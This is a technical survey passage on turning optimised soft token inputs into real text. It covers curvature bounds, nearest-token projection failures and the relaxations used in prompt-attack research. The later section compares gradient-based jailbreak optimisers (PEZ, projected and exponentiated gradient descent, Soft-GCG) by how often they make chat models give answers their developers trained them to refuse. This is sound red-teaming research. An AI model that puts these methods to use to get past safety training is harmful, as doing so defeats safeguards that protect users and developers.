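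Lipschitz bounds for single layers multiply when the layers are stacked, and the product can become too large to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting their Lipschitz bound. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21.2% of tokens in internet text correctly, against 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. For a reward whose useful range is a few points, a bound that large puts no practical limit on how much rounding could change it. The true constant may be far smaller, since this model's internal values stayed far from the worst case, but computing it exactly is intractable.

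### Estimating the drop from curvature

A more informative estimate uses the curvature at the soft input. Draw a text from the weights, and let $\delta$ be the combined difference between its token embeddings and the averaged embeddings. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$R(e + \delta) \approx R(e) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top H \delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now average over all draws. The differences average to zero, because $e$ is the mean of the embeddings, so the gradient term disappears. The last term becomes half the trace of $H\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings under the weights. Therefore

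$$G(q) - F(q) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname{tr}(H \Sigma) .$$

The drop is large where the reward curves sharply downwards along directions in which the candidate tokens differ. For $r(e)$ at equal weights, the second derivative is −8 and the variance is 0.25, so the estimated drop is ½ × 8 × 0.25 = 1. This estimate is exact because the curve is quadratic.

Positions are independent in this calculation, so $\Sigma$ contains no covariance between them, and only the curvature within each position matters. In the two-token example, when the reward is $e_1 + e_2 - 2e_1e_2$, it gives the right score for all four texts and is linear in each position. Its only curvature is therefore between positions, so there is no drop from $G$ to $F$. When there are drops at separate positions, they accumulate. A loss of 0.02 at each of 100 positions, too small to notice at any one of them, adds up to 2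 points.

The covariance is zero when all the weight is on one token and tends to grow as the weight spreads over tokens that are far apart. Tejaswi and colleagues observed a related pattern in diffusion language models, where the mismatch between the reward model's discrete inputs and the continuous logits grew sharply with the entropy of the token distribution.

The expansion is reliable only if the curvature stays about the same between the averaged embedding and the tokens. Token embeddings can be too far apart for that, and the estimate may then have the wrong sign. Sampling can estimate the drop without any assumption about curvature. The average reward of, say, 50 texts drawn from the final weights estimates $F(q)$, and subtracting it from the relaxed reward estimates the drop.

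### Why optimisation ends on curved peaks

If gradient ascent on $G$ has converged to a local maximum at which some position still mixes several tokens, the estimated drop from rounding is never negative. At such a position, weight can move in either direction between any two of the mixed tokens. If the reward curved upwards along that direction, a small move one way or the other would raise it, and the point would not be a maximum. The curvature must therefore be zero or negative in every direction in which the mixed tokens differ, and these are the directions that enter the covariance. Where the reward does curve upwards, optimisation pushes the weights towards a single token, so the position needs no rounding. If the signs of the curvature were random instead, the drop would be negative about as often as positive, and rounding would gain reward about as often as it lost it.

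Maximising the relaxed reward $G$ also tends to select peaks with a large drop. $G$ is the expected text reward $F$ plus the drop $G - F$, and gradient ascent can raise $G$ by increasing either part. If two peaks have equally good texts, the one with the larger drop has the higher $G$. A more thorough search is more likely to end at a point where the drop makes up much of the score.

The curvature argument assumes convergence, so if a run stops after a few steps, the curvature at that point may still be positive or negative. Yuan and colleagues and ∇-Reasoner both penalize improbable text, and with such a penalty the argument applies to the reward and penalty combined. Free vectors have no weights to average over, but at a peak the reward curves downwards or stays flat in every direction, so to second order, moving to any nearby token lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged.

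An optimiser can also push the weights towards single tokens before it rounds. In the example of $r(e)$, shifting them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.05 shrinks the drop from 1 to 0.19. The relaxed reward also falls to 0.19, because the reward after rounding is 0 in both cases.

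## Why does replacing each vector by its nearest token so often fail?

Freely chosen vectors come without token weights, so the usual way to turn them into text is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. This takes one pass over the embedding table and doesn't require running the model. On language models, it usually loses most of the optimiser's gain, and sometimes all of it.

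### Nearest by which measure

By Euclidean distance, the token for a vector $v$ is

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert v - E_k \rVert ,$$

and by cosine similarity it is

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \frac{v^\top E_k}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert E_k \rVert} .$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Some researchers use the dot product $v^\top E_k$ instead, which favours long embeddings.

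Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and dot product can each give a different nearest token. For example, suppose $v = (2, 0)$ and there are three tokens, A at $(0.5, 0)$, B at $(2, 1)$ and C at $(4, 3)$. A has the highest cosine similarity because it points in the same direction as $v$, B is the shortest distance away, and C has the largest dot product. If all token embeddings had the same length, the three measures would always give the same token, but in real models the lengths vary.

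Whichever measure a method uses, the rule handles each position separately and ignores what the vector does inside the model.

### Prompts whose nearest tokens spell something else

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed early on that the nearest tokens can be unrelated to what the vectors do. It studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors that need not match any token and that are added to each input to make an unchanged language model perform a task. The researchers chose a text in advance, then looked for a prompt that did the task well and whose nearest tokens, by dot product, spelled that text.

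To find one, they minimised

$$\text{task loss}(p) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert p - E_{\text{text}} \rVert^2}{L} ,$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $L$ its length, $E_{\text{text}}$ the embeddings of the chosen text and $\gamma$ usually 0.01. Training started from the text's own embeddings. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Of the 62 texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. For comparison, the researchers trained prompts of the same lengths without the distance term.

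| Task | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with distance term | Word overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics, 4 classes | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective, 2 classes | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought, 6 classes | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

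An overlap of 94% generally means a single word differs. One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy while its nearest tokens spelled, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The text can even contradict the task, as in the researchers' example of a prompt that classifies sentiment while its nearest tokens spell an instruction to flip it. Choosing text that correctly described the task did not help, since accuracy fell by about 1.5% of its value on average whether or not the text was relevant.

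The researchers paired every text with all five tasks. Nearest-token projection therefore turns five vector prompts, each of which performs a different task, into nearly the same text. Since one text cannot perform all five tasks, high accuracy for the vectors doesn't imply high accuracy for the text.

Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, and that the model's later layers can respond very differently to two vectors that share a nearest token. Models with more layers and parameters seem to have more of this freedom. On the two-class film reviews, the relative loss in accuracy was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest. Very short prompts allowed less freedom, and with only four vectors, the overlap with the chosen text stayed below 60%.

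These prompts ended up near unrelated text because the training objective pushed them towards it. The experiment shows that such prompts exist, but not where an optimiser ends up when the objective doesn't favour a particular text.

### Twenty soft tokens that made a model answer in German

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, rounded vectors that could take any position in embedding space before rounding. Akar wanted to make two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, answer English prompts in German by adding a 20-token suffix to each prompt.

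The optimiser's target came from a steering vector, a direction that strengthens some behaviour when added to a model's hidden states. Akar built one by averaging the differences between hidden states on German and English versions of the same questions and answers. The optimiser then adjusted the suffix to reproduce the hidden states that the steering vector would have caused. The loss was the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states, summed over four layers and over the chat-format tokens just before the answer.

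With the steering vector at strength 1, soft tokens made Gemma answer in German on 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen on 28. When Akar replaced each soft token with the token of highest cosine similarity, the resulting suffixes produced no German answers. If German answers count as the reward and the models otherwise reply in English, none of the gain survived.

Suitable text did exist. Akar also ran a discrete search towards the same target, changing one token at a time. These are the percentages of prompts answered in German:

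| Model | Soft tokens, strength 1 | Discrete search, strength 1 | Soft tokens, strength 2 | Discrete search, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.67% | 53.33% | 93.33% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.33% | 80.00% | 70.00% | 96.7% |

At strength 2, Qwen's soft tokens often led to empty answers, probably because the target was too extreme for the model to decode. The discrete search results are noisy. Running the Gemma search at strength 1 in higher numerical precision raised its result from 53.33% to 70.00%, a difference Akar considers within the variation between random seeds.

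The table bounds the two parts of the loss. On Gemma, the best soft tokens gave 29 German answers out of 30 and the best discrete suffixes gave 26, so the relaxation gap accounts for at most 3 of the lost answers and rounding loss for at least 26. On Qwen, the discrete suffixes gave 29 and the soft tokens 28, so there is no sign of a relaxation gap. Some real text of the same length could have kept nearly everything that projection lost.

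### How far a vector can move before it stops working

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a single free vector, placed before a mathematics problem, to make certain words more probable in the output of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama (*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*). Replacing the vector with the nearest token by Euclidean distance typically returned the loss to its level before training. Choosing the token by cosine similarity, by a third distance measure, or after reducing the number of dimensions also failed.

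To see how precisely the vector had to be placed, the researchers trained two vectors from different random seeds and evaluated points on the straight line between them,

$$e(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, e_1 + \alpha\, e_2 .$$

Near either end of the line, the loss stayed low, so a small move did little harm. When Zhang and colleagues projected each point to its nearest token, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the two ends. They conclude that the nearest token is usually farther away than a vector can move without losing its effect. The same distance appears in the Lipschitz bound, which allows a larger drop in reward the farther rounding moves the vectors.

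If so, a vector that tolerates more error might still work after projection. The researchers added random noise to the vector at every training step, so that only a vector that worked despite the noise could reach a low loss. Training still converged with noise of 0.2, ten times the standard deviation of the individual numbers in the model's embedding table (about 0.02), but the loss after projection was high at every noise level.

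This result is odd if tolerance depends only on distance. The model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so noise of 0.2 in each dimension moves a vector by about $0.2 \times \sqrt{4096} = 12.8$, about ten times the length of a typical token embedding (1.3). The vector could evidently tolerate very long moves in random directions.

The direction of the move probably matters more. Random noise spreads over all the dimensions, so it shifts the vector by only about 0.2 along any particular direction. Projection removes everything that distinguishes the vector from its nearest token, including whatever produces the effect. The vector may also have grown much longer during training, which would make the noise relatively small and put the tokens further away. Either way, robustness to noise is a poor predictor of robustness to projection.

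Zhang and colleagues also tried projecting during training, in case the vector had drifted too far by the end. Every 300 steps they replaced it with its nearest token and continued training. The loss jumped at each projection and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink over time. Each time, training moved the vector back to a good position away from the tokens, with no visible progress towards a token that worked.

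### Where working vectors lie

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, measured how far some very effective vectors are from real tokens. They trained adapters that convert the output of a speech-recognition network into vectors, one for each short stretch of audio. An unchanged language model receives these vectors in place of token embeddings and transcribes the speech. With the best adapter, wrong, missing and extra words totaled 2.98% of the number of words spoken in clean recordings.

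The researchers found a median cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 between a speech vector and its nearest token, depending on the adapter and the language model. Real tokens are much closer to one another, with a median of 0.55 to 0.63 between a token and its nearest neighbour. In Gemma-2-2B, none of 12,000 speech vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.189 with any of about 164,000 tokens. By a rough calculation, a random vector in that model's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the nearest of 164,000 randomly scattered tokens, so the speech vectors are only slightly closer to tokens than random vectors would be.

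A low cosine means a long move. If a vector and a token both have length $r$ and their cosine is $c$, the distance between them is

$$r \sqrt{2 - 2c} ,$$

which is $1.33\,r$ for a cosine of 0.12. Setting the vector to zero would move it by only $r$. Replacing it with its "nearest" token is therefore a bigger change than erasing it.

The assumption of equal lengths is about right for the two Gemma models that Kielian and colleagues used, where speech vectors are 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token embedding. On Qwen2.5-1.5B they are almost 13 times as long, so projection also shortens them greatly. Length can strongly affect performance. In another experiment, the researchers replaced most of the token embeddings that Gemma-3-4B needed for a test with ones mapped from a different model. When they adjusted the lengths to Gemma's own average, the model answered up to 77.48% of the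 two-choice questions correctly, compared with 78.73% with its original embeddings. When they kept the same directions but set every length to 1, accuracy fell to chance.

### Moving vectors closer to tokens

Working vectors are so far from tokens that bringing them closer before rounding might help. Kielian and colleagues in effect tried this while moving speech vectors from one language model to another. They fitted a linear map on tokens that both models share, to turn each token's embedding in the first model into roughly its embedding in the second, and then applied the map to speech vectors.

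One version of the map brought the vectors close to tokens in the second model. Their median cosine similarity to the nearest token was 0.42 to 0.63, similar to that of real tokens, but the second model still could not transcribe them. When the vectors were mapped from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-4B made 2.7 errors per spoken word.

The researchers had also trained a separate adapter directly for the second model, which showed where the vectors should have gone. For the same stretch of audio, the mapped vector and the directly trained one had a median cosine of 0.08. A map trained on the speech vectors themselves raised this to 0.55 and lowered the error rate to 3.22%. Its output was still far from the tokens, with no cosine above 0.16 against the 5,000 compared. The map fitted on tokens had moved the vectors into the region where tokens lie, but working speech vectors lie elsewhere.

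This shows that a vector can be close to a token by cosine similarity and still not work. It doesn't test rounding directly, because the mapped vectors were still not tokens and the language model had also changed.

Kielian and colleagues also found a case where projection would probably help. When they mapped token embeddings between models with a rotation, the nearest token was correct for about 98% of held-out tokens. But even with the vectors' lengths corrected, the model scored only 52% to 56% on the two-choice questions, close to chance. Replacing each vector with its nearest token would restore nearly all the original embeddings, and presumably most of the model's performance. Nearest-token projection suits vectors that are distorted copies of tokens. A reward gradient does not generally produce such copies, because it moves vectors in whatever direction raises the score.

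### Is the rule just too crude?

All this evidence might show only that one crude rounding rule works badly. The German experiment partly supports that interpretation, because good suffixes existed and projection failed to find them.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, also found token strings that work but that a reader would be unlikely to guess. They took a prompt, collected 100 of a model's responses to it, and searched for another token string that made those responses as probable as possible. They compared each string with the original prompt by KL divergence, which is zero when two prompts lead to identical distributions of responses. For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", a readable reconstruction by GPT-4 had a divergence of 19.4, while a garbled string from the search had 3.7. When the search started from GPT-4's reconstruction, it found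 a string with lower divergence than the reconstruction for 92 of 100 prompts. A rounding procedure that only considers natural wording could therefore also miss good strings.

A better measure of distance is unlikely to be enough. Khashabi and colleagues proved that nearest-neighbour projection under any metric maps infinitely many continuous prompts to the same text. The nearest tokens therefore do not determine what a continuous prompt does.

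Converting one vector at a time is also a limitation. The speech adapters produce a vector for every short stretch of audio, far more vectors than the sentence has words. No rule that turns each vector into one token can be expected to reproduce the sentence, even though it is ordinary text that the language model can recover from the vectors.

So the objection is fair to procedures that run the model on candidate tokens or read the whole sequence together, since these failures do not rule them out. But the failures show that a high score for free vectors is not evidence that the nearest text also scores well, though it is often treated as such.

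### Why image tokens round so well

In image generation, rounding can do almost no harm. Some image generators also produce tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which a decoder turns into a picture. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, studied generators that choose all of an image's tokens in a single step. They decoded images from soft tokens, which here are weighted averages, and from real tokens sampled with the same weights.

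The two sets of images looked nearly identical. The mean squared difference between them was $6.02 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $3.84 \times 10^{-6}$ for the tokenizer's own error when it encodes and reconstructs an image. Taking the most probable token at each position worked as well as sampling, with FID scores (which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones) of 1.57 and 1.56.

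Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the generators by passing the gradients of two reward models back through the soft tokens. The generator's score on GenEval, a separate test of whether images match their prompts, rose from 0.42 to 0.51.

These soft tokens were already close to real ones, because the generator put most of the weight at each position on a few candidates. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on the difference between the score of the averaged tokens and the average of their individual scores. If the top token has a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$, this bound is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. When they raised the softmax temperature to spread the weights over more tokens, training became less stable and the results got worse, so image tokens don't always round well.

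Wrong tokens also do less damage in images than in text. A picture often looks similar when a few of its tokens change, because its neighbouring parts carry overlapping information. Changing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning or make it ungrammatical. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason why one-step generation is harder for text. If each of 100 positions puts 99% of its weight on the intended token, independent sampling returns exactly the intended sequence only 37% of the time. In an image, the one or two wrong tokens might go unnoticed.

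Taking the most probable token at each position would avoid those errors. But free vectors have no token probabilities, and they can drift away from real tokens unless the optimiser includes a step or penalty to keep them close.

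## Which relaxations from prompt-attack research survive conversion to tokens?

Keeping soft tokens close to real ones is a central problem in prompt-attack research, which looks for short strings that make a language model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. A chat interface accepts only text, so researchers usually score the string after converting it to tokens, which makes this literature a useful test of optimisers. Most of these optimisers minimise the cross-entropy loss of a chosen continuation, which is the same as maximising a reward equal to the log-probability the model assigns to it.

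### Running the model only on real tokens

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, introduced an algorithm called PEZ, which keeps two versions of a prompt: a list of free vectors $P$ and a list of real token embeddings $P'$. Each step has three parts:

1. Replace each vector in $P$ with its nearest token embedding, which gives $P'$.
2. Run the model on $P'$ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
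3. Apply this gradient to the free vectors, so that $P \leftarrow P - \gamma \nabla L(P')$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.

After the last step, PEZ projects $P$ once more and returns the tokens.

Some earlier methods also projected at every step, but they kept only the projected tokens. If a gradient step is too short to bring a vector closer to a different token, the projection undoes it. Suppose the tokens are at 0 and 1, and each gradient step moves a vector 0.2 toward 1. A method that keeps only the projected token returns to 0 every time. The free vector in PEZ moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and its nearest token changes on the third step. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, where accumulating small updates in a continuous copy gives better results.

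PEZ is a straight-through estimator, so it computes the reward only at real tokens and never counts a high-scoring blend as a gain. On the earlier curve $r(e)$, ordinary gradient ascent ends at a blend between tokens A and B. PEZ moves up from A until B is nearer, then moves back because the slope at B is −4. It alternates between the two tokens, which both score 0, and correctly shows no gain. But the slopes it follows still describe the space between tokens, so they can lead it to the wrong token.

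Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on harmless classification tasks with GPT-2 Large, and also trained soft prompts made of free vectors. The last column below divides the accuracy gained with real tokens by the accuracy gained with free vectors:

| Task | Template only | PEZ tokens | Free vectors | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 80.84% | 88.12% | 93.35% | 58% |
| News topics, 4 classes | 58.34% | 77.06% | 92.76% | 54% |
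| News topics, 4 training examples per class | 58.34% | 73.99% | 79.93% | 72% |
| News topics, 2 training examples per class | 58.34% | 70.07% | 74.92% | 71% |

The researchers optimised the tokens and the free vectors in separate runs, so these ratios don't measure the share of a gain that survives conversion. The ratio is higher with few training examples mainly because the free vectors gain less. On news topics, they gain 17 to 22 points with few examples and 34 with the full training set.

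The continuous copy explains only part of PEZ's success. A simpler method that kept only the projected tokens reached 87.56% on film reviews and 74.36% on news topics, and PEZ scored 0.6 and 2.7 points higher. Both methods did much better than Akar's projection after optimisation, which lost the whole effect, though on a different task.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues looked for eight-token descriptions of images. They optimised each description with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and gave the result to an image generator. A larger CLIP model then compared the new images with the originals. Descriptions from PEZ scored between 0.60 and 0.71 on four sets of images, while free vectors scored 0.41 to 0.55. This shows that free vectors can fit one scorer in ways that do not carry over to the next model, even though the generator used the same text encoder.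 PEZ's higher scores don't mean that more than 100% of the gain survived, because the final score came from a different model than the one used for optimisation.

### Adding noise to the token weights

Gumbel-softmax sampling uses token weights instead of free vectors. At each position, the optimiser stores a logit $\phi_k$ for every token $k$, adds a random number $g_k$ from the Gumbel distribution, and computes

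$$s_k = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\phi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

The model receives the soft token $\sum_k s_k E_k$, and the gradient passes through it to the logits. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ concentrates each draw more on a single token. Suppose three tokens have underlying weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the soft token has weights of about 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09. At 0.1, the second token gets more than 99%. The probability that a token gets the largest weight in a draw equals its underlying weight, which is 30% for the second token.

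At a low temperature, each draw is therefore almost a real text, and the average score over draws is close to $F$, the expected reward of texts sampled from the weights, so little of that score can come from blends. At a high temperature, the model sees averaged embeddings again, and the problems of $G$ return.

However, the optimiser can produce sharp draws without having settled on a text. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that nothing in the method pushes the underlying weights towards single tokens. In the example, every draw at a temperature of 0.1 may be almost entirely one token while the underlying weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Taking the most probable token at each position can then give a poor text, as in the earlier two-token example.

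### Projecting the weights after each step

Geisler and colleagues instead optimise the weights directly, without noise. An ordinary gradient step can make weights negative or change their sum, so they first project the result back onto the simplex, the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. The nearest point on the simplex is

$$q_k = \max(s_k - \psi, \, 0),$$

where $s_k$ is the weight after the gradient step and $\psi$ is the number that makes the results sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 require $\psi = 0.1$ and become 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The fourth token now has a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. It can come back if a later gradient step raises its weight enough.

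A second projection limits how widely the remaining weight can spread. It uses the Gini index,

$$S(q) = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2 ,$$

which is the probability that two tokens drawn independently from $q$ differ. The index is 0 when one token has all the weight and $1 - 1/n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. Let $c$ be the equal split among the tokens with non-zero weight. Weights with index $S^*$ all lie at the same distance from $c$, namely

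$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - S^* - 1/n} .$$

If $q$ is closer to $c$ than this, the projection pushes it straight outwards:

$$q' = c + \rho \, \frac{q - c}{\lVert q - c \rVert} .$$

For weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, two targets give these results:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| After, with a target of 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
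| After, with a target of 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

With the stricter target, the formula gives the third token a weight of −0.04. A second simplex projection removes this token but leaves the index slightly above the target. Geisler and colleagues accept this error because they repeat the projection at every step, so the weights eventually meet the target.

The curvature estimate from the theory of rounding shows why this should help. If all candidate embeddings are the same distance $D$ apart, their total variance under the weights is $\tfrac{1}{2} D^2 S(q)$, where $S(q)$ is the Gini index. If the reward also curves equally in every direction, lowering the index from 0.62 to 0.50 reduces the estimated difference between $G$ and $F$ by 19%. However, real embeddings are not equally far apart. An even split has the same Gini index whether the two words are near-synonyms or unrelated,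 but averaging unrelated words probably distorts the input much more.

The projection also favours whichever tokens are ahead at the time, whether or not they score well. Applying it too early can commit the optimiser to the wrong token.

### Keeping the best text found along the way

The rounded text can get worse while the relaxed reward improves. Geisler and colleagues therefore round after every update by taking the most probable token at each position, run the model on the result, and store the text if it is the best so far. If many steps pass without an improvement, they restart from the stored text. At the end they return the best text found, which may not come from the final weights.

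Suppose the starting text scores 1. Over three steps, the relaxed rewards are 2, 3 and 4, and the rounded texts score 1.2, 2.0 and 1.4. If we keep the last text, the surviving share of the gain is 0.4/3, or 13%. If we keep the best text but still divide by the relaxed gain at the last step, the share is 1/3, or 33%. Dividing by the relaxed gain at the best text's own step gives 1/2, or 50%. A paper that keeps the best text needs to state which relaxed reward it used.

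This kind of selection needs only one extra evaluation per step and works with any of the relaxations. The result is the best of hundreds or thousands of scored texts, so a fair baseline should have a similar number of attempts.

### The 2024 comparison

Geisler and colleagues compared their method with Gumbel-softmax sampling and with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a discrete search that tries real token replacements. On Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023, these were the success rates after 60 seconds per request:

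| Method | Success | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 87% | 28.2 |
| Discrete search | 83% | 0.3 |
| Gumbel-softmax sampling | 40% | 29.3 |

All three rates were measured on real tokens, so they already include any loss from rounding. Projected descent took about 1,700 steps in a minute and discrete search took 18, though the times for projected descent are averages over 25 requests processed in parallel. With 100 requests, the 4-point difference between their rates could easily be chance. The difference between projected descent and Gumbel-softmax sampling is too large to be easily explained by chance, and these two relaxations ran at nearly the same speed.

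The researchers also tested their method without the entropy projection and without variable length, which works by gradually switching tokens on or off. With neither, the mean cross-entropy was 0.092. Adding variable length lowered it to 0.085, and adding the entropy projection as well lowered it to 0.078. The total improvement corresponds to raising the target's probability from about 91.2% to 92.5%. The standard errors were 0.014 for the simplest version and 0.009 for the full one, so these results don't establish that the entropy projection helps.

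Most of the advantage over Gumbel-softmax sampling must then come from optimising the weights directly with the simplex projection, as Geisler and colleagues also conclude. In one run on another model, the projections reduced the candidates at each position from about 65,000 to 10 on average. That still leaves $10^{20}$ combinations for a 20-token text, and the optimiser sometimes needed many steps to find a better one.

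### Newer relaxations

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, replaced the simplex projection with exponentiated gradient descent. It multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on the gradient and then rescales:

$$q_k \leftarrow \frac{q_k \exp(-\eta \, \partial L / \partial q_k)}{\sum_j q_j \exp(-\eta \, \partial L / \partial q_j)} ,$$

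where $\eta$ is the step size. If the factor is 2 for the second of our three tokens and 1 for the others, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The weights stay positive and sum to 1, so this method needs no separate projection, but it also never removes a token completely. To make the weights sharper, the researchers add a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the largest weight at each position, and they increase its strength during the run. Like Geisler and colleagues, they keep the best rounded text.

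The basic update provably converges to a critical point if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. The proof covers only the relaxed loss, so it guarantees nothing about the rounded text. It also doesn't cover the version with the Adam optimiser used in the experiments.

Biswas and colleagues compared four methods on five models, with 200 requests per model. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated judges agreed. Averaged over the models, exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 41.6% of requests, discrete search on 35.8%, and projected gradient descent on 26.7%. Optimising free vectors and then projecting them to their nearest tokens came last on every model, averaging 19.0%. Some of those successes may not come from the added tokens, since the comparison doesn't include a success rate for the requests alone.

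Projected descent did worse here than in 2024, when it matched discrete search. Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code was not public. They also gave every method the same number of steps rather than the same running time, which favours discrete search because each of its steps tests many candidates. Projected descent beat discrete search only on a version of Vicuna, the model family on which Geisler and colleagues had tuned it. Its good result in 2024 may be partly due to that tuning.

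Soft-GCG returns to Gumbel-softmax sampling but lowers the temperature during the run, so the soft tokens gradually turn into real ones. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) designed this schedule in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* to close what they call the projection gap, the loss in performance from converting soft tokens at the end. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes per run, compared with 81 minutes for discrete search, and succeeded more often. Running discrete search afterward brought no benefit.

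On Google's newer Gemma 3 models, the success rate was 58% with 1 billion parameters, 34% with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion. The smallest model, with 270 million, had a rate of 100%, but its answers had become incoherent. They still counted as successes because the test only checked for typical refusal phrases.

Older relaxations did poorly against current discrete searches in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which gave 14 optimisers the same limit on computation and ranked them by the lowest loss they reached on real tokens, over 180 runs each on four recent models. PEZ and Gumbel-softmax sampling trailed most of the discrete searches, including one that picked its candidates at random. The Gumbel-softmax version kept its temperature fixed, so its ranking is little evidence of how well Soft-GCG would do. The comparison did not include projected or exponentiated gradient descent.

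Ben-Tov and Sharif also set several of the discrete searches to discard candidates whose tokens change when the text is tokenised again. The published algorithms for projected and exponentiated gradient descent score the rounded token IDs without this check, so their losses may differ slightly from those for the same text once it is retokenised.

### No paired losses

The papers on projected descent, exponentiated descent and Soft-GCG do not report the loss of the soft tokens alongside the loss of the text rounded from them, so we can't calculate what share of the gain survives rounding for any of these methods. A high success rate after rounding shows that the method found good text, but not how much better the soft tokens were.

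This makes failures hard to interpret. When Soft-GCG fails on the largest Gemma model, the soft tokens may have lost their effect in rounding or never worked at all. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models encode refusal in a more distributed way, and note that Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the optimisation harder. A relaxed loss from the end of each run would at least have shown whether to look for the cause in the optimisation or the rounding.

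Biswas and colleagues plot a median loss that falls almost to zero within 200 steps, but they don't say whether they measured it on the weights or on the rounded text. Even a near-zero loss on the text would not guarantee success, because the loss covers only the chosen continuation, while the judges read the whole answer.

### Applying these methods to rewards

A success rate can miss some of the loss from rounding. If a soft input makes the target continuation 99% probable and its rounded version makes it 70% probable, both may count as successes. When the goal is a higher reward, the drop in reward from soft tokens to text matters even if the text still scores higher than the starting text. The 87% success rate for projected descent is therefore not evidence that 87% of a reward gain would survive.

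Prompts are also easier to round because they don't have to be readable. The loss depends on the model's output after the string, so any string with the right effect will do. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) measured readability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model chooses from at each position. With a five-token prompt of garbled word pieces, GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 87.6% accuracy, and the prompt's perplexity was above a million. With a fragment naming a film director and one of his films, accuracy was 87.5% and the prompt's perplexity was 13.

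Shi and colleagues found the readable prompt by adding a fluency term to the loss. For ten-token prompts, this raised average accuracy on each of their three tasks (from 87.55% to 88.86% on film reviews, for example), so making prompts more fluent doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the typical perplexity on film reviews only fell from about 940,000 to 19,000, whereas ordinary prose usually has a perplexity in the tens. That is too high for a response to a person, though such text can still be useful as a prompt.

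Starting from readable text may not keep the result readable. Akar's discrete search, which had no fluency term, worked about as well starting from a plain request to answer in German as from a row of identical letters. Akar concludes that the search does not preserve coherence between tokens.

A reward model scores the response itself, but it also gives high scores to some unreadable token sequences, so an optimiser for responses needs a separate constraint on fluency. That constraint leaves fewer acceptable tokens at each position, and which tokens are acceptable depends on their neighbours. Replacing one token with a near-synonym of a different grammatical form can make a sentence in the response ungrammatical, though the same change may do no harm in a free-form prompt.

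PEZ's classification results probably also overstate what to expect for rewards. Shi and colleagues found that effective prompts tend to be related to the topic and to correct the model's bias towards certain labels. Many different strings can do this, so an optimiser has many acceptable solutions. Fewer strings are likely to score well when the reward is for a helpful answer to a particular question.

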